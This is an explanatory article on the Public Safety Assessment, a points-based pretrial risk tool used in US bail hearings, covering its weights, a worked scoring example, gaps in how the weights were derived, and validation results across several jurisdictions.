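# Opacity in the Public Safety Assessment and inflated belief in algorithmic prediction in courts

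## Bail hearings and how the Public Safety Assessment scores a person

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points-based tool that US courts use soon after an arrest, when a judge decides whether the arrested person will wait for trial at home or in jail. It turns nine facts about age, charge and criminal record into two scores, each from 1 to 6, and a flag. One score estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date, and the other estimates the risk of a new arrest before trial. The flag marks an elevated risk of a new arrest for a violent offence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy that renamed itself Arnold Ventures in 2019, paid for the tool and owns it.

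The foundation published the PSA's point values in 2016, but critics call the tool opaque. The dispute is now about how the researchers arrived at those points, what a given score means, and why a court attaches a particular recommendation to it. Opacity here means any gap between what a tool does and what the people affected by it can find out, whether the cause is secrecy, missing documentation or missing explanation. Some critics also argue that unexplained scores lead judges, lawmakers and the public to expect more of prediction than it can deliver. Both arguments depend on how the hearing works and how the score is calculated.

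### What the judge decides at a first appearance

Judges use the PSA at one hearing, the first appearance, which ideally takes place within a day of the person's arrival in jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the judge's main choice as whether to release the person until the case ends and, if so, on what conditions. The judge does not decide guilt at this hearing. Almost every jurisdiction lets the judge release the person on only a promise to return. The judge can also add conditions such as monitoring, or set money bail, a sum that the person must deposit with the court before leaving jail. Someone who cannot raise the sum stays in jail even though the judge has not ordered detention. If the judge does order detention, the person stays in jail until trial regardless of what they could pay.

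Imai and colleagues studied these choices in Dane County, Wisconsin, where release on only a promise to return to court is called a signature bond. Judges chose a signature bond in about three quarters of the 1,891 cases in the data and required cash in the rest.

Bail decisions mainly concern two risks, that the person will not come back to court (flight) and that the person will commit a new crime before the case ends (danger). State laws weigh these risks differently. Imai and colleagues cite Arizona and Iowa as places that direct judges to consider both, along with other factors, and New York as one that looked only at the risk of non-appearance. In federal law, the Bail Reform Act of 1984 made danger a ground for detention, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act three years later in *United States v. Salerno*. The Court held that the Eighth Amendment's bail clause does not limit the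 government to preventing flight. As the Court described the statute, the government must still show by clear and convincing evidence, at a hearing where the defence can respond, that no release conditions will reasonably assure the safety of others.

Advocates of release have since quoted the same opinion's statement that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial the "carefully limited exception". The line appears in *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the Arnold-funded project that now publishes the PSA's guides and research.

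A judge at this hearing has other information besides the PSA. In Dane County the file always included a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described how long the person had lived in the area, where they worked and what family they had nearby, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or the person's record.

### Why reformers wanted a score

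Critics of cash bail argued that it sorts people by money, when the legal criteria are flight risk and danger. On 3 October 2012, New Jersey's county jails held 1,547 people, 12 per cent of the inmates in the 19 counties that supplied data, solely because they could not pay $2,500 or less. When it announced the PSA, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2013) said that more than 60 per cent of people in American jails were awaiting trial, at a cost of $9 billion a year, and that fewer than one court in ten used a data-driven risk assessment. These figures come from an advocate's press release for its own product, but they show what the foundation thought the problem was.

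*Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the sheet in which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation made the PSA's weights public, argues that low-risk people who cannot pay bail stay in jail while high-risk people are frequently released. It says a risk-based system would release the first group and detain the "relatively small number of defendants who need to be in jail". Detaining the right people depends on someone being able to tell the two groups apart at the hearing, and the foundation built the PSA for that purpose. The sheet also contrasts risk with the criminal charge as a basis for decisions, and the PSA's scores for missed court dates and new arrests do not depend on the current charge.

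Adopting a risk score and ending cash bail are separate reforms, though campaigners have often promoted them together. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, adopted the PSA in 2017. Its cashless policy for misdemeanours came from a 2019 settlement. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* that the settlement followed a finding that the county's cash system made poverty worse without "meaningfully" promoting public safety. The policy survived a legal challenge in October 2026.

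### Who made the PSA and where courts use it

The researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp developed the tool under contract to the foundation. According to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), which an Arnold Ventures researcher reviewed, preliminary work began in 2011 and the tool was ready in 2013. The developers chose from hundreds of candidate facts, including drug use, mental health, employment and housing. Some of these facts come only from interviewing the arrested person, and the developers found that the interview answers did not improve the predictions. They left the interview out, which saves staff time and lets a court score a person from records alone.

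Kentucky was the first to use the tool, then called the PSA-Court. All 120 of its counties were using it from July 2013, four months before its public announcement. By 2015, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) counted dozens of jurisdictions using it, including three entire states. In July 2018, after more than 600 jurisdictions had expressed interest, the foundation made the tool available to every court that wanted it (*Pretrial Risk Assessment Now Available to All Interested Jurisdictions*, 2018).

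APPR's *Implementing the PSA* currently lists four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities in 24 other states as users. The counties and cities range in population from 657 in Harding County, New Mexico, to ten million in Los Angeles County, and 67 of them are in California or New Mexico. Three counties joined in 2026: El Dorado in California, Guilford in North Carolina and Coddington in South Dakota. The list gives the year each place adopted the PSA but doesn't record whether any have stopped using it. APPR says the PSA is used for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

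Of the 148 local users, 114 adopted the PSA in 2020 or later. Arizona, New Jersey and Utah adopted it in 2017 and 2018. Most courts that use the tool today therefore adopted it after the weights were public, though older articles may describe the formula as secret.

The foundation charges nothing for the PSA, but APPR's *Terms of Use* bar courts from changing the factors, their weights or the formula without the foundation's written permission. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, a federally sponsored guide for practitioners, therefore lists the tool as both free and proprietary.

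### The nine facts and their points

The PSA keeps three point totals. The FTA total is for failure to appear, the NCA total is for new criminal activity, and the violence total is for new violent criminal activity. The same fact can add to one, two or all three totals, and by different amounts. The points below come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) and match those the foundation published in 2016.

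| Fact on the record | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aged 22 or younger at the current arrest | – | 2 | – |
| 2. Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| 2a. Current offence is violent and the person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| 3. Another charge pending at the time of the arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| 5. Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
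| 5a. Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| 6. Prior violent convictions: one or two | – | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Prior violent convictions: three or more | – | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Missed pretrial court dates in the past two years: one | 2 | 1 | – |
| 7. Missed pretrial court dates in the past two years: two or more | 4 | 2 | – |
| 8. Missed pretrial court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| 9. Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
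| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Before the judge sees the scores, a second set of tables converts the raw FTA and NCA totals to scales of 1 to 6 and the raw violence total to a yes or a no.

| Scaled score | FTA points needed | NCA points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 to 13 |

Totals of 0 to 3 points produce no violence flag, and totals of 4 to 7 all produce the same flag. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021), a statistical paper on the Dane County experiment, lists the same weights and cut-offs.

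A pending charge adds more points to the NCA total than any other yes-or-no item, and it raises a person with no other points from a score of 1 to a score of 3. The current charge affects only the flag, so two people with the same age and record get the same FTA and NCA scores whether the police arrested them for shoplifting or for murder. Without a current violent charge, a person gets the flag only if they have a pending charge and at least three prior violent convictions, which come to exactly 4 points.

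Race and sex play no part in the calculation, and neither do address, work, housing and health. Age is the only demographic fact.

The definition behind each line of the table affects the score. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts the assessment to people aged 18 or over whom the police have booked into jail, and the evidence to official adult records, so nothing the person says in an interview counts. A prior sentence to incarceration means a single sentence of 14 days or more, even if the person served it over ten weekends or got out early. A suspended prison term that no court activated does not count. The manual counts convictions by charge rather than by case, so two violent convictions from one incident count as two.

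A missed court date counts if the court responded to it, usually by issuing a warrant. It counts even if no record shows that the summons arrived. A person who says they were in hospital that day still gets the points, though staff may pass the explanation to the judge separately. If someone has two cases listed before the same judge at the same hour and doesn't attend, that counts as two missed dates and adds 4 failure-to-appear (FTA) points instead of 2.

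The outcome "failure to appear" means missing at least one hearing before the case ends and the court responding to the absence. "New criminal activity" means a new arrest, or a citation or summons in place of one, for an offence that could carry jail. The foundation's early publications describe this as the risk that someone will "commit a new crime". APPR now calls it "new criminal arrest", which is more accurate because the measure doesn't require a conviction.

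### One person, scored

Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old on a non-violent charge while an earlier charge is still pending. The person's record has one misdemeanour conviction, one missed court date in the past two years, and no sentence to incarceration.

| The person's record | FTA | NCA | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-violent current charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
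| One prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No sentence to incarceration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | score 4 | score 5 | no flag |

If the same person were arrested on their 23rd birthday instead, the two points for age would disappear, the NCA total would fall from 7 to 5, and the NCA score would fall from 5 to 4. In the simplified version of Dane County's recommendation grid that Ben-Michael and colleagues printed, a 5 on either scale was the threshold for cash bail, so the recommendation for this person would have changed from cash bail to a signature bond. Any tool that sorts ages into bands needs a cutoff somewhere, but the foundation's 2016 sheet gives no reason for setting this one at 23, so a person arrested the day before that birthday has no stated rationale to contest.

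The PSA uses a person's age at arrest, so their score for new criminal activity (NCA) can fall after they miss court. Suppose the court releases our 22-year-old, who then misses a hearing and turns 23 before police make an arrest on the resulting warrant. Suppose also that prosecutors file no new charge for the missed hearing, and that both missed dates fall within two years. Under APPR's manual, staff update the missed dates and the age and leave the other answers unchanged. The FTA total rises from 4 to 6, for a score of 5. But the second missed date adds one point to the NCA total and the birthday removes two, so the total drops from 7 to 6 and the score from 5 to 4.

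Local legal definitions can change the score more than a birthday does, even though the weights are the same everywhere. Suppose the 22-year-old has already pleaded guilty to the pending charge, another misdemeanour, and is waiting for sentence. Some jurisdictions treat a case as finished at the plea and others at sentencing, and under the manual, staff must follow local practice. Where the case ends at sentencing, the charge is still pending and the NCA score stays at 5. Where it ends at the plea, the charge becomes a conviction, so the three points for a pending charge no longer apply. The conviction adds no points because the person already has a misdemeanour conviction. The NCA total is then 4, which gives a score of 3.

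### A tally, with no learning in it

A person can do all of the sums above by hand. *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), fits the points and conversions onto a short chart that a lawyer can fill in at a client's side. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the scores as deterministic functions of the nine factors, meaning that the same answers always produce the same result.

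Courts nonetheless have to use software. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025) states that scoring by hand is "strictly prohibited", to avoid human error. The rule makes sense for an office that handles thousands of cases, but it is little evidence of how complicated the tool is. In most places, according to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a staff member looks up the record and enters the answers, and the software adds up the points. In a few jurisdictions, the software pulls some or all of the answers directly from the databases.

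The program also does not learn from the cases it scores. Its developers fitted a statistical model to old case records once, before the 2013 launch, and rounded its output to whole points. If half the people with an NCA score of 2 in some county turned out to have new arrests, people with the same records would still get a 2 there the next year, and would continue to until the foundation revised the tool. Other systems retrain on new data or combine thousands of inputs in ways their designers struggle to trace. The PSA does neither, so any opacity it has does not come from the complexity of its calculation.

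Errors are more likely when staff look up a person's record. They must search other states' records, decide whether an unfamiliar offence there counts as violent, and choose between conflicting dates of birth. APPR bars them from completing an assessment while the state or national criminal history database is down. It also requires every report to list the person's result on each of the nine factors beside the scores. This lets a defence lawyer spot a conviction that belongs to someone else and recalculate the scores in a minute or two, but only if the lawyer receives the report. APPR advises courts to give the scores to the person charged and to both sides' lawyers, and its readiness guide describes the report as available to them "in most jurisdictions".

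### Where something can stay hidden

An accused person might fail to learn about any of five things that connect the criminal record to the judge's ruling: the weights, how they were derived, what a score means, the local grid that turns scores into recommendations, and how the judge used the result. Only the history of the weights involves secrecy in the strict sense. Any trouble with the others comes from unpublished records or unstated reasons.

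Until 2016, the PSA's weights were confidential, and courts signed agreements not to disclose them. The foundation still does not license the source code of its scoring software, but a person can check a score without it.

Derivation covers the choice of case records, the cleaning that removed about half of them, the definition of the outcomes, the statistical model and the rounding that produced the points. This is the least documented stage, though an outline is public. Lowenkamp told the Stanford researchers that the weights came from odds ratios, a standard measure of how strongly a fact is associated with an outcome, which the developers rounded to make scoring easier. The factsheet omits the unrounded figures and accounts for the discarded cases only in general terms. A reader of the published table can see that a pending charge adds 3 points to the NCA total, but cannot tell whether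 the 3 was rounded from 2.6, 3.4 or some other figure.

Interpreting a score requires outcome rates, such as the share of people with a 5 on the six-point scale who have a new arrest. Neither the score nor the weights give these rates. The Stanford factsheet has them for the cases used to develop the original scales. Rates in a particular county years later may be quite different, so they have to be measured there. APPR lists that local check among its best practices, but not among the core requirements that bind every user.

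Each jurisdiction sets its own recommendation grid, or matrix, which matches PSA scores to release conditions. The PSA by itself recommends nothing. An accused person therefore cannot learn from the nationally published weights why a 5 leads to stricter conditions than a 4 in their county. Whether anyone wrote down the reason depends on the county.

The judge may follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it. APPR's core requirements control what goes on the report, but they don't require the judge to explain what the report contributed to the decision. The 22-year-old in the example could have the full report, recalculate all three totals from the published tables, find no mistake, and still not know whether the score of 5 affected the ruling.

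## How the weights were derived and what remains undocumented

Neither the PSA's developers, VanNostrand and Lowenkamp, nor the foundation appears to have published a technical report on how they derived the weights, in 2013 or since. A reader has to piece the derivation together from short documents written for courts. These documents give the same outline but differ on some figures, and they omit most of the intermediate decisions.

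### Nine borrowed datasets

The fullest account is *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, an undated handout from Arnold Ventures. The developers looked for existing datasets that covered more than one jurisdiction and had already been used to build or test a pretrial tool, and nine qualified. Seven came from Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia, and covered 189 counties and cities. The other two came from the federal system (U.S. Pretrial Services and the District of Columbia) and covered all 94 federal judicial districts. According to a factsheet that Arnold Ventures reviewed in 2019, the records date from October 2001 to December 2011.

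The localities and districts add up to 283, which later descriptions round to 300 jurisdictions. Readers of that figure could assume a more even spread than the handout lists. Kentucky had 120 of the 189 localities, Virginia 35, and the other five states 34 between them. The foundation has not published how many cases came from each dataset, so outsiders can't tell how far one or two large datasets determined the weights.

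The mix matters because tools like the PSA often predict less well in a new population, as Hess and Turner (2020) noted in *Validation of the PSA in Los Angeles County*. Of the four states that now use the PSA statewide, only Kentucky is among the seven. California and New Mexico have nearly half of the local users, but the training data included people from those states only if they were in federal court.

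### Half the cases drop out

The nine datasets held 1,515,051 cases, and the developers based the tool on 746,525 of them. According to the handout, they kept only cases in which the person got out of jail at some point before the case ended. *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a slide presentation on the North Carolina courts' website, adds a second condition, that the file had to contain both the risk factors and the outcomes. The 2019 factsheet likewise mentions both detained people and incomplete records.

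None of these accounts shows how many of the 768,526 cases were discarded for each of the two reasons. The developers had little choice but to exclude people who stayed in jail throughout, since people in custody can't skip a hearing the way released people can. But a researcher can drop incomplete records, repair them or estimate the missing entries, and each option leaves a different set of people in the data.

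The foundation has publicly used both totals. Its 2016 sheet gives 1.5 million cases, while Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research now gives approximately 750,000. The smaller figure is accurate for the weights.

### From 960 candidates to nine facts

The datasets contained 960 potential risk factors, which the slides sort into types such as current offence, criminal history, substance use, education and community ties. The developers began with a meta-analysis, combining results from separate bodies of data. They then ran bivariate analyses, which compare one fact with one outcome, and multivariate analyses, which consider several facts together. The multivariate step is needed because facts overlap: most people who have served a sentence also have a conviction, and only a joint analysis can estimate what the sentence adds to the prediction.

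According to the handout, when any of the nine selected factors was present, missed court dates and new arrests were at least "5 percent" more common, and violent arrests were nearly twice as common. The first figure is ambiguous. If 20 per cent of people without a pending charge miss court, "5 percent" more could mean 25 per cent or 21 per cent. These effects also can't be the whole selection rule, because the handout attributes them to all nine factors, yet age adds nothing to the failure-to-appear total and missed court dates add nothing to the violence total. The developers must have used another test to decide which factors went into which total, and they haven't published it.

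### From odds ratios to whole points

Lowenkamp's brief account of the weights is that they came from logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the chance of a new arrest, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact on the record, and each b is a coefficient the software estimates from the data. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the factor by which that fact multiplies the odds when the other facts stay the same. Lowenkamp's reasons for rounding the odds ratios to whole points included easier scoring and better performance in new places. The second reason is reasonable because coarse weights are less likely to reflect the quirks of one dataset.

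Rounding the odds ratios to whole points can distort scores, and the size of the distortion depends on the unpublished decimals. The PSA adds points, although odds ratios combine by multiplication. On the new-criminal-activity scale, a person with a pending charge gets 3 points, as does a person with a misdemeanour conviction, a felony conviction and one recent missed court date, at 1 point each. Suppose the pending charge had an odds ratio of 2.6 and the other three factors had 1.4 each. The three together would multiply the odds by about 2.7, so giving both people the same total would be fair. If the odds ratios were instead 3.4 for the pending charge and 1.2 for each of the others, the three together would multiply the odds by only 1.7, half the effect of the pending charge. Both sets of figures round to the published points.

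An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, so rounding alone would give a point to a fact that predicts nothing. Presumably a separate rule excluded such facts.

Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, object that a sum of points assumes the factors don't affect one another, when age and prior convictions probably do. The objection holds except on the violence scale, where a violent charge earns an extra point if the person is 20 or younger. The developers may have tried and rejected other combinations, but there is no public list of what they tried.

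In the last step, the developers grouped the point totals into bands. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) explains that the developers found no discernible difference in missed court dates between people with 3 points and people with 4, so they gave both groups a score of 4. They used the same reasoning to set the bands for new arrests. A reader could check this with the rates for each total, but those are not public either.

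### The first check, and what is on the record now

The developers then tested the finished tool on other cases. The foundation's research summary of November 2013 mentions one state and one major city. The slides, which are later, describe more than 500,000 cases from two states and from three localities in the Northeast, Southwest and Midwest, without naming any of them. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment*, a research summary revised in 2021, describes "a different mix of jurisdictions", which could include some of the places that supplied the training data.

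Later research has focused mostly on the finished tool. APPR's *PSA Research* page divides this research into studies of how well the PSA predicts and studies of how courts implement it. The table below shows what is and isn't documented about how the weights were derived, as of late 2026.

| Step | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | The nine datasets, total cases, dates | Cases per dataset; the records themselves |
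| Exclusions | Two reasons; number of cases left | How many cases each reason removed; cleaning rules; whether one person could count several times |
| Outcomes | Definitions that courts use today | How each older dataset recorded missed dates, arrests and violence; treatment of blank entries |
| Choice of facts | Number and broad types of candidates; stages of analysis | Full list of candidates; results at each stage; rejected versions |
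| Model | Logistic regression | Coefficients, margins of error, any adjustment for differences between courts |
| Points and bands | The final values; general reasons for rounding and grouping | Unrounded odds ratios; rounding rule; outcome rates for each raw total |
| First check | Approximate size; types of place | Names of the places; a full report of results |
| Analysis code | Nothing | All of it |

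Developers of other tools have published more. *Advancing pretrial assessments* describes how its authors built a newer pretrial tool, the Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen, from the records of 28,147 people.

### How a cleaning rule can change a weight

To see why the cleaning rules matter, suppose researchers have records on 2,000 released people, half of whom had a pending charge when arrested. In some records, the field for a new arrest is blank.

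| Invented data | New arrest | No new arrest | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending charge (1,000 people) | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| No pending charge (1,000 people) | 150 | 750 | 100 |

One researcher drops the blanks because the outcome is unknown. The odds of a new arrest are then 300 to 500 for people with a pending charge and 150 to 750 for the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 3.0 and a weight of 3. A second researcher reasons that police databases record arrests but rarely record their absence, so a blank probably means there was no new arrest. The odds are then 300 to 700 and 150 to 850, which gives an odds ratio of 2.4 and a weight of 2.

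Both rules are defensible, and a careful researcher would look into why the blanks occurred before choosing one. For the 22-year-old in the earlier example, the second rule would lower the new-criminal-activity total from 7 to 6 and the score from 5 to 4, which would change the recommendation in the simplified Dane County grid.

Hess and Turner faced the same problem with real records in Los Angeles. The courts gave them files on bookings, criminal histories, warrants and demographics, but only 22 per cent of bookings were linked to a case with a sentence date. Without that date, the researchers couldn't tell whether a later arrest came before or after the case ended. They ran four analyses, noting that combining all the possible choices would produce hundreds.

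| Los Angeles records included | Cases | Missed court | New offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Complete records only | 56,465 | 54% | 49% |
| B. A, plus records with incomplete charges and cases that ended after 2018 | 112,440 | 62% | 57% |
| C. B, plus cases with an estimated end date | 183,749 | 58% | 53% |
| D. C, with damaged charge entries repaired where possible | 183,663 | 58% | 53% |

New offences rise after version A partly because the measure changed. Version A counted only new arrests, while the other versions also counted offences in court records. Some of the charges recovered by the repairs in version D disqualified people from the study, so D has 86 fewer cases than C.

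The PSA ranked people about equally well in all four versions of the data. The chance that it scored a random person who missed court above a random person who didn't stayed between 72 and 75 per cent. This is good evidence that the tool can still rank people well when records are messy. But Hess and Turner applied the existing weights to each version instead of deriving new ones, so their result doesn't show how much the weights themselves depend on how the data are cleaned.

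Hess and Turner's figures show that dropping incomplete records can change who is in the data. In version A, 42 per cent of cases involved a prior felony conviction, compared with 54 per cent in version B. They suggest that someone with a short record has fewer chances of a badly entered charge, though the exclusion of cases that ended after 2018 may also explain some of the gap. VanNostrand and Lowenkamp also discarded incomplete records. If the same pattern held in their data, they estimated the weights from people with shorter records than the people courts see.

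A similar choice is how to treat people with an empty criminal history. About 60 per cent of the people in the Los Angeles bookings had no history record. Many were probably first-time arrestees, but Hess and Turner couldn't confirm this and excluded them to avoid wrongly treating someone as having no convictions. The PSA's developers must have met such files too, but how they handled them is not public.

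### What counted as a missed court date

The current rule is clear that a missed hearing counts only if the court responds to it. The 2018 *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions*, which Utah's courts host, defines the terms for staff who score new cases. But the training records are older, and separate agencies compiled them for their own purposes. Arnold Ventures itself says in a policy brief on criminal justice data that definitions vary widely between agencies, which makes records hard to merge.

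If one court issues a warrant as soon as a person misses a hearing, and another telephones the defence lawyer and sets a new date, only the first records a failure to appear. When a researcher pools data from both, people in the stricter court will have more missed dates in their past and in the current case because that court records more of them. Unless the model adjusts for the court, the link between past and future absences will look stronger than it is.

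This could affect the largest weight in the PSA, the 4 points for missing two or more court dates in the past two years. Past absences very likely predict future ones, and courts that test the tool keep finding that defendants with higher failure-to-appear scores miss more hearings, but the size of the weight is in doubt. Publishing the model's specification would show whether the developers made the adjustment.

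New arrests raise a similar problem. The PSA's definition includes citations and summonses, but Lovins and Magnuson counted only jail bookings when they tested the tool in Oregon. Hess and Turner found three possible measures in the Los Angeles files (bookings, court filings or either one) and noted that a weapons charge recorded at booking might not appear in the case prosecutors later filed. Violent arrests are even harder to measure because they depend on a list of which offences count as violent. California's judicial council had agreed on a list of 226, and the Los Angeles team had to add 120 entries to match the way clerks had written the charges.

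### Outcomes exist only for people whom judges released

The developers could observe missed court dates and new arrests only among people who were released, and judges don't release people at random. Better records would not remove this problem.

A grid in the slides, covering about 30,000 people, shows the scale of the problem. Among people with the lowest score on both six-point scales, 90 per cent were released. Among those who scored 5 for failure to appear and 6 for new criminal activity, only 38 per cent were released, so about six in ten have no outcome to count.

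Suppose that two people in that group have identical records, and the judge releases the one whose employer vouches for them at the hearing. If people with such support return to court more often, the released people will look safer than the whole group is, and the model would give too little weight to the facts that make judges cautious. A judge might also detain someone because the charge is grave, even though that person would have come to every hearing. That would make the released group look riskier than the whole.

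The grid may contain evidence of this. Among released people who scored 5 on both scales, 25 per cent missed court. People who scored 5 for failure to appear and 6 for new criminal activity were released less often, and 18.5 per cent of those released missed court. Careful selection by judges would produce such a drop, but the second figure comes from only about 150 released people, so the difference could easily be chance.

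The developers kept data on anyone released "at some point in the pretrial process", whether after a day or after five months. Someone released after a day had far longer to miss a hearing or be arrested. Some statistical methods correct for this unequal time at risk, and others try to correct for selective release, but neither kind appears in the public accounts.

### What outsiders can test without the original files

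The foundation can fairly defend some of these gaps. The developers borrowed the records from public agencies and earlier projects, which may have restricted their use. Criminal histories are also sensitive, and someone's age, county, charges and court dates can identify them even without a name. Arnold Ventures says that many agencies make it hard to share data even where the law allows it. After speaking to the San Francisco public defender's office, Faddoul and colleagues concluded instead that the foundation was probably shielding the tool from competitors and criticism. This is a guess, and they report that the foundation did not respond to their request for an interview about another part of the design.

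Privacy can't explain all of the gaps in the documentation, because coefficients, cleaning rules, lists of rejected factors and most analysis code contain no personal information. Faddoul and colleagues asked for the statistical model, the cleaning method, the method for labelling outcomes and anonymised samples of the data, and only the samples pose a serious privacy problem.

The stronger defence is that people can test whether a formula works without knowing where it came from. A county can score its past cases with the published points and check whether missed hearings and arrests rise with the score, as several have done. A judge who wants to know what a score of 5 means locally will learn more from such a test than from any document from 2013, since even a tool with a perfectly documented derivation could fail in Los Angeles.

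A local test can't show whether another reasonable set of weights would have treated particular people better, or why the developers rejected it. It is also affected by selective release, because the county, too, has outcomes only for people who were released. If the county's courts are quick to issue warrants, the test will count those warrants as failures to appear, as the training data may have done. Researchers with enough local cases could estimate their own odds ratios, which would reveal any weight that fits the county badly, but the county could not change that weight without the foundation's permission.

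Multnomah County's test shows how much readers can learn from a short description of method. Lovins and Magnuson started with 34,920 assessments and kept 7,077. They included only closed cases, counted each person once and used the first assessment in each case, and they explained each rule in a paragraph or two. A reader can object to a rule, such as the restriction to closed cases, which will tend to be the quicker ones, particularly in a study that covers only two and a half years.

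Their report also contains an error. It lists 2,246 people in the lowest group for failure to appear, but its breakdown by sex lists 2,151 men and 586 women in that group, or 2,737 in all. The 2,246 matches the count for the lowest group on the new-arrest scale, so someone probably copied the wrong row. Readers can catch this error because the report includes both sets of counts, but no such counts are public for the 746,525 cases behind the PSA's weights.

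## What a score means and how well it predicts

The judge sees a person's failure-to-appear (FTA) score as a whole number from 1 to 6. A 4 means more risk than a 3, but it doesn't mean a 40 per cent chance of missing court, or four times the risk of a 1, or even that the person will probably miss a hearing. To find the percentage for a 4, someone has to count how many released people with that score missed court and how many didn't.

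### From a score to a percentage

Training slides from Volusia County, Florida, now public, give two sets of percentages for the FTA score. One set apparently comes from the cases the developers used to build the tool, and the other from courts already using it.

| FTA score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court, apparent training data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 40% |
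| Missed court, tool in use | 12% | 16% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 30% |

The 22-year-old in the earlier example has an FTA score of 4. In the training data, 31 of every 100 people with that score missed a hearing. In the courts that used the tool, 23 of every 100 did. Even among people with a 6, most come to court.

The order of the scores is the same in both rows, but the gap between the highest and lowest is smaller in practice. People with a 6 missed court four times as often as people with a 1 in the training data, and two and a half times as often in practice. Someone who saw only the training figures would overstate the risk at a score of 6 by a third. The gap normally shrinks somewhat, because a formula usually fits the cases it was built on better than new ones. Judges may also have detained the riskiest people with high scores, or ordered supervision that got them to court. Neither row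 shows how many people each percentage is based on, which courts they came from or how long they were free, so a reader can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

### The same score in three places

Researchers validate a risk tool by scoring people whose outcomes they already know and checking whether the outcomes it predicts are more common at higher scores. *The Public Safety Assessment: A Re-Validation* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018) did this for 164,597 Kentucky cases from July 2013 to December 2014 in which the person was released from jail before the case ended. The researchers were only partly independent, because the foundation supplied the data and the PSA's developers had already worked out each person's risk factors.

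DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, scored 20,209 people who left jail before their cases ended in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. They were booked in 2017 and 2018, before the county used the PSA, so the scores could not have influenced who was released. The table compares these two studies with the 56,465 complete records that Hess and Turner analysed in Los Angeles. Each figure is the number of people out of 100.

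| Score | Missed court: Kentucky | Fulton | Los Angeles | New arrest: Kentucky | Fulton | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 30 | 4 | 13 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | 57 | 11 | 29 | 49 |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | 80 | 15 | 36 | 70 |
| 5 | 26 | 24 | 92 | 20 | 45 | 84 |
| 6 | 32 | 39 | 94 | 26 | 52 | 81 |
| Everyone | 15 | 16 | 54 | 11 | 24 | 49 |

(The Fulton report prints 20.8 per cent for new arrests at a score of 2, but its own counts give 20.3.)

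The bottom row gives the base rates, the share of all released people who had each outcome, regardless of score. The weights are the same in all three places, so the 22-year-old scores 4 for failure to appear (FTA) and 5 for new criminal activity (NCA) in each. In Kentucky, about 20% of people with that FTA score missed court, and about 20% of people with that NCA score were arrested again. The figures are 21% and 45% in Fulton County, and 80% and 84% in the Los Angeles records.

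The Los Angeles figures describe an unusual group, because they leave out people without a criminal-history record. Police had released more than half of the rest with a citation, and 65 per cent of those people missed court. Los Angeles cases also took longer, with an average of 208 days from booking to sentence. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an average pretrial period of 109 days for Kentucky. A person who is free for twice as long has more hearings to miss and more time in which to be arrested, and the PSA does not adjust for this.

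The original data give little reason to expect the same percentages everywhere. Before exclusions, about 900,000 of the roughly 1.5 million source cases came from the federal system, according to a footnote in the Kentucky study. Federal defendants differ enough from state defendants that researchers in the federal courts built a separate tool for them.

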